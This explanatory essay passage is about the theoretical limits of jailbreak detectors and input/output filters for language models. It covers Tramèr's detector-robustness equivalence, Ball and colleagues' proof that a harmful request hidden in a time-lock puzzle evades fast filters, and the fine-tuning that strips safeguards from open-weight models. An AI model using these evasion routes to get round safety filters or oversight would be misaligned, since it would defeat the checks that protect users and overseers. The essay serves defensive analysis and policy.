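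Tramèr defines a detector as a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust at distance ε if it labels the original image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. Tramèr showed how to turn any such robust detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

Suppose a detector is robust at distance 2, and an attacker alters a picture of a cat by a distance of 1. The new classifier first runs the detector on the altered picture. If the detector gives a label, it must be "cat". If the detector rejects the picture, the classifier searches within distance 1 of it for an image the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the original picture is within that range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 1 + 1 = 2 from the original, so the detector must label it "cat".

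Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, because a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε.

The search is far too slow to be practical, but it can help check claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One detector's claimed accuracy of 75% on small photographs at a distance of 2.9 implied a slow classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30% accuracy. Most of the 14 evaluations had used fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors. Slow classifiers could still be much more robust, but Tramèr knew of no way to gain robustness from extra computation alone.

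The theorem doesn't apply directly to jailbreaks. It needs a measure of distance between inputs, and there is no agreed measure for prompts, since two requests can mean the same thing without sharing a word. A language model's defences also only need to withhold the harmful answer, not recover the original request. Still, a detector and a model trained to refuse both have to recognise disguised harm, so any advantage the detector has must come from something else, such as a narrower subject, better training data or being able to see the model's answer.

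### The impossibility result on filters

A second theoretical limit is that, for some models, no filter can recognise every harmful prompt if it runs much faster than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that take little time to make but a long time to solve, however many processors the solver has. The standard candidate, from 1996, asks for

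*s* = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to square *r* again and again, *t* times in a row. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Honest users word their requests in many ways. A program that imitates them uses random bits to choose its words.
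2. An attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle that looks like random bits, and uses those bits to choose the words instead. The resulting prompt reads like an innocent one.
3. The model works back from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle and answers the request inside.
4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. If it could tell these prompts from innocent ones in some other way, it could also tell the puzzle from random bits, which the assumption rules out.

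The filter must therefore let the harmful prompts through or block innocent ones at nearly the same rate.

The third step needs a model built to look for such puzzles, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour is contrived. The theorem shows that no fast filter is safe for every possible model, but it does not show that any given deployed model is open to jailbreaks, as Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT. The theorem also doesn't predict how often ordinary attacks succeed or how long they take to find.

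"Much faster" is a demanding condition here too. In the version Marinov and Fitzgerald set out, a model that takes *t* steps defeats filters that take fewer than about *t*^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5, a model that takes a million steps would defeat filters limited to about a thousand steps. The proof doesn't cover a guard model that takes a tenth of the protected model's time. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the result by suggesting that any safety system with fewer resources than the model will always have vulnerabilities.

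The theorem still points to a practical problem, because a small detector can miss requests it can't decode whether or not anyone has built a special model. Quanta Magazine describes related work in which the filters on several commercial chatbots let through disguised requests that the models behind them could understand.

The theorem closely fits the case where a company or regulator puts a filter around a model that someone else trained and may have tampered with. In a revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball and colleagues conclude that government auditors should have access to a model's internals, including its weights.

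### Ways around the limit

The theorem covers filters that see only the prompt, so it doesn't apply to activation probes. Once a model has decoded a disguised request, its activations may contain the decoded version, which a probe can read without repeating the decoding. This removes the gap in computing power, but the probe may still not recognise the harm. In Karne's tests, the probes read Gemma's own activations but missed most of the reworded requests that Gemma answered.

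A detector can also check the model's answer. In the construction above, the special model answers the hidden request just as an ordinary model would answer it openly, so the harmful text is visible to a detector that reads the output. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about output filters, which holds even for filters with more computing power than the model, but it concerns answers whose harm takes longer to work out than the time available to any filter. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. They agree that an output filter is simple to build where harm is easy to see in the text.

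An output classifier that waits before stopping an answer can let some harmful text through. Sharma and colleagues checked what users would have seen before their classifier stopped an answer, and found harmful information in about 1.2% of roughly 10,000 jailbreak attempts.

Another reply is to give the detector as much computing power as the model. The theorem about prompts doesn't rule this out, but Marinov and Fitzgerald list two objections. If a detector that capable is trustworthy, the developer could use it in place of the model, and if it isn't, the developer has to align it as well.

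Both objections are weaker when developers guard their own models. A detector only has to classify text, and that is easier to train and test for than answering every kind of request. The larger obstacle is computing, since running a second model of equal size on everything would roughly double the amount needed. A cascade avoids most of that increase, but it depends on a first stage that uses little computing. This brings back the gap in computing power unless the first stage is a probe.

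The last reply is that a detector doesn't have to catch everything if it makes attacks expensive enough. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a weapons project in which every step must succeed. With a fully detailed answer, a novice completes a step 95% of the time, and with half the detail, 50%. Going by their most successful tester, they assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail for 60% of steps and half for the rest. The chance of completing one step is then

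0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the chance of success falls from 7.7% (0.95⁵⁰) to about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰). Over five steps, it falls only from 77% to 27%. The calculation exaggerates the protection because it assumes that the steps are independent and that the novice never notices a mistake and asks again. A universal jailbreak would also undo most of the protection, because whoever found one could get full detail at every step. Still, the example shows why partial protection helps much more against a long project than against a harm that takes one or two answers.

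### When users can download the model

None of these replies helps once the developer has published a model's weights. People can run the model on their own computers and leave out the detector, whether it is a guard model or an activation probe. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that such users can trivially disable outside filters and that nobody can monitor use centrally. The developer therefore can't ban accounts and loses most of the data it would need to learn about new attacks. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) makes the same point about rules on who may use a model.

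Publishing a detector with the weights is still worthwhile, because a company that builds a service on the model can run the detector to protect its users from accidents and its service from misuse. The detector offers no protection against someone who downloads the model to misuse it.

A model keeps its refusal training when its weights are released, but further training can remove it. *Open Technical Problems* counts thousands of published text models that people have trained specifically to disable their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that open models may also weaken the defences of closed ones, since attackers can freely study an open model to find flaws that similar closed models share.

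Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start might be a more durable approach. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed material relevant to biological threats from the training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as models protected by later safety training.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, a reply from October 2026, casts doubt on the explanation. It points out that two models can make identical predictions yet respond differently to the same training step, depending on how their weights encode what they compute. Changing only that encoding gave an unfiltered model much the same apparent resistance with little effort, so the filtering itself may have contributed little or nothing to the filtered model's resistance. A model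 can also pick up related knowledge from harmless material, and an attacker can build on that knowledge.

Developers who want to publish weights should therefore test the model as an attacker would use it, after further training on harmful data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this kind of worst-case test. If the result is too dangerous, the remaining protection is to control who receives the model. Anthropic does this with hosted access. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), only vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences can use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic can withdraw that access later, which would be impossible if people had copied the weights.

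### Where the model's judgement or fixed limits should lead

Ball and colleagues conclude from their theorems that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. There is a good argument for this in ordinary use, because a model has to work out what the user wants before it can carry out a disguised request. It therefore has the information it needs to refuse, which a weaker detector may lack. But the theorems don't show that a model will use that information well. The special model in the proof interprets the harmful request correctly and answers it anyway, and many ordinary jailbreaks succeed in much the same way.

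A separate detector works best in a hosted service that faces a few severe, well-defined dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The developer can write down what to block, the harm is usually visible in the text, and an attacker needs many answers. The developer can also see new attacks and update the detector. Many of the wrongly blocked requests come from scientists whose legitimate work is close to the blocked topics, so the service needs a way to verify them.

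The model's judgement matters more when the same words can be harmful or useful depending on the conversation. A question about a dangerous dose of medicine may come from a worried parent or from someone considering suicide. A detector can block the answer or pass the case on, but a well-trained model can give the emergency advice, leave out the rest and ask what has happened. Developers also have to rely more on the model's judgement for business customers whose records they may not keep.

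For an agent that can spend money or delete files, fixed limits should come first, because one missed attack can do irreversible damage. Detectors can then be used to choose which permitted actions need a person's approval. The same order makes sense for a company that runs a model it didn't train and can't inspect. Ball and colleagues' theorem applies most directly to that situation. A spending limit holds even if someone has built the model to evade the filter.
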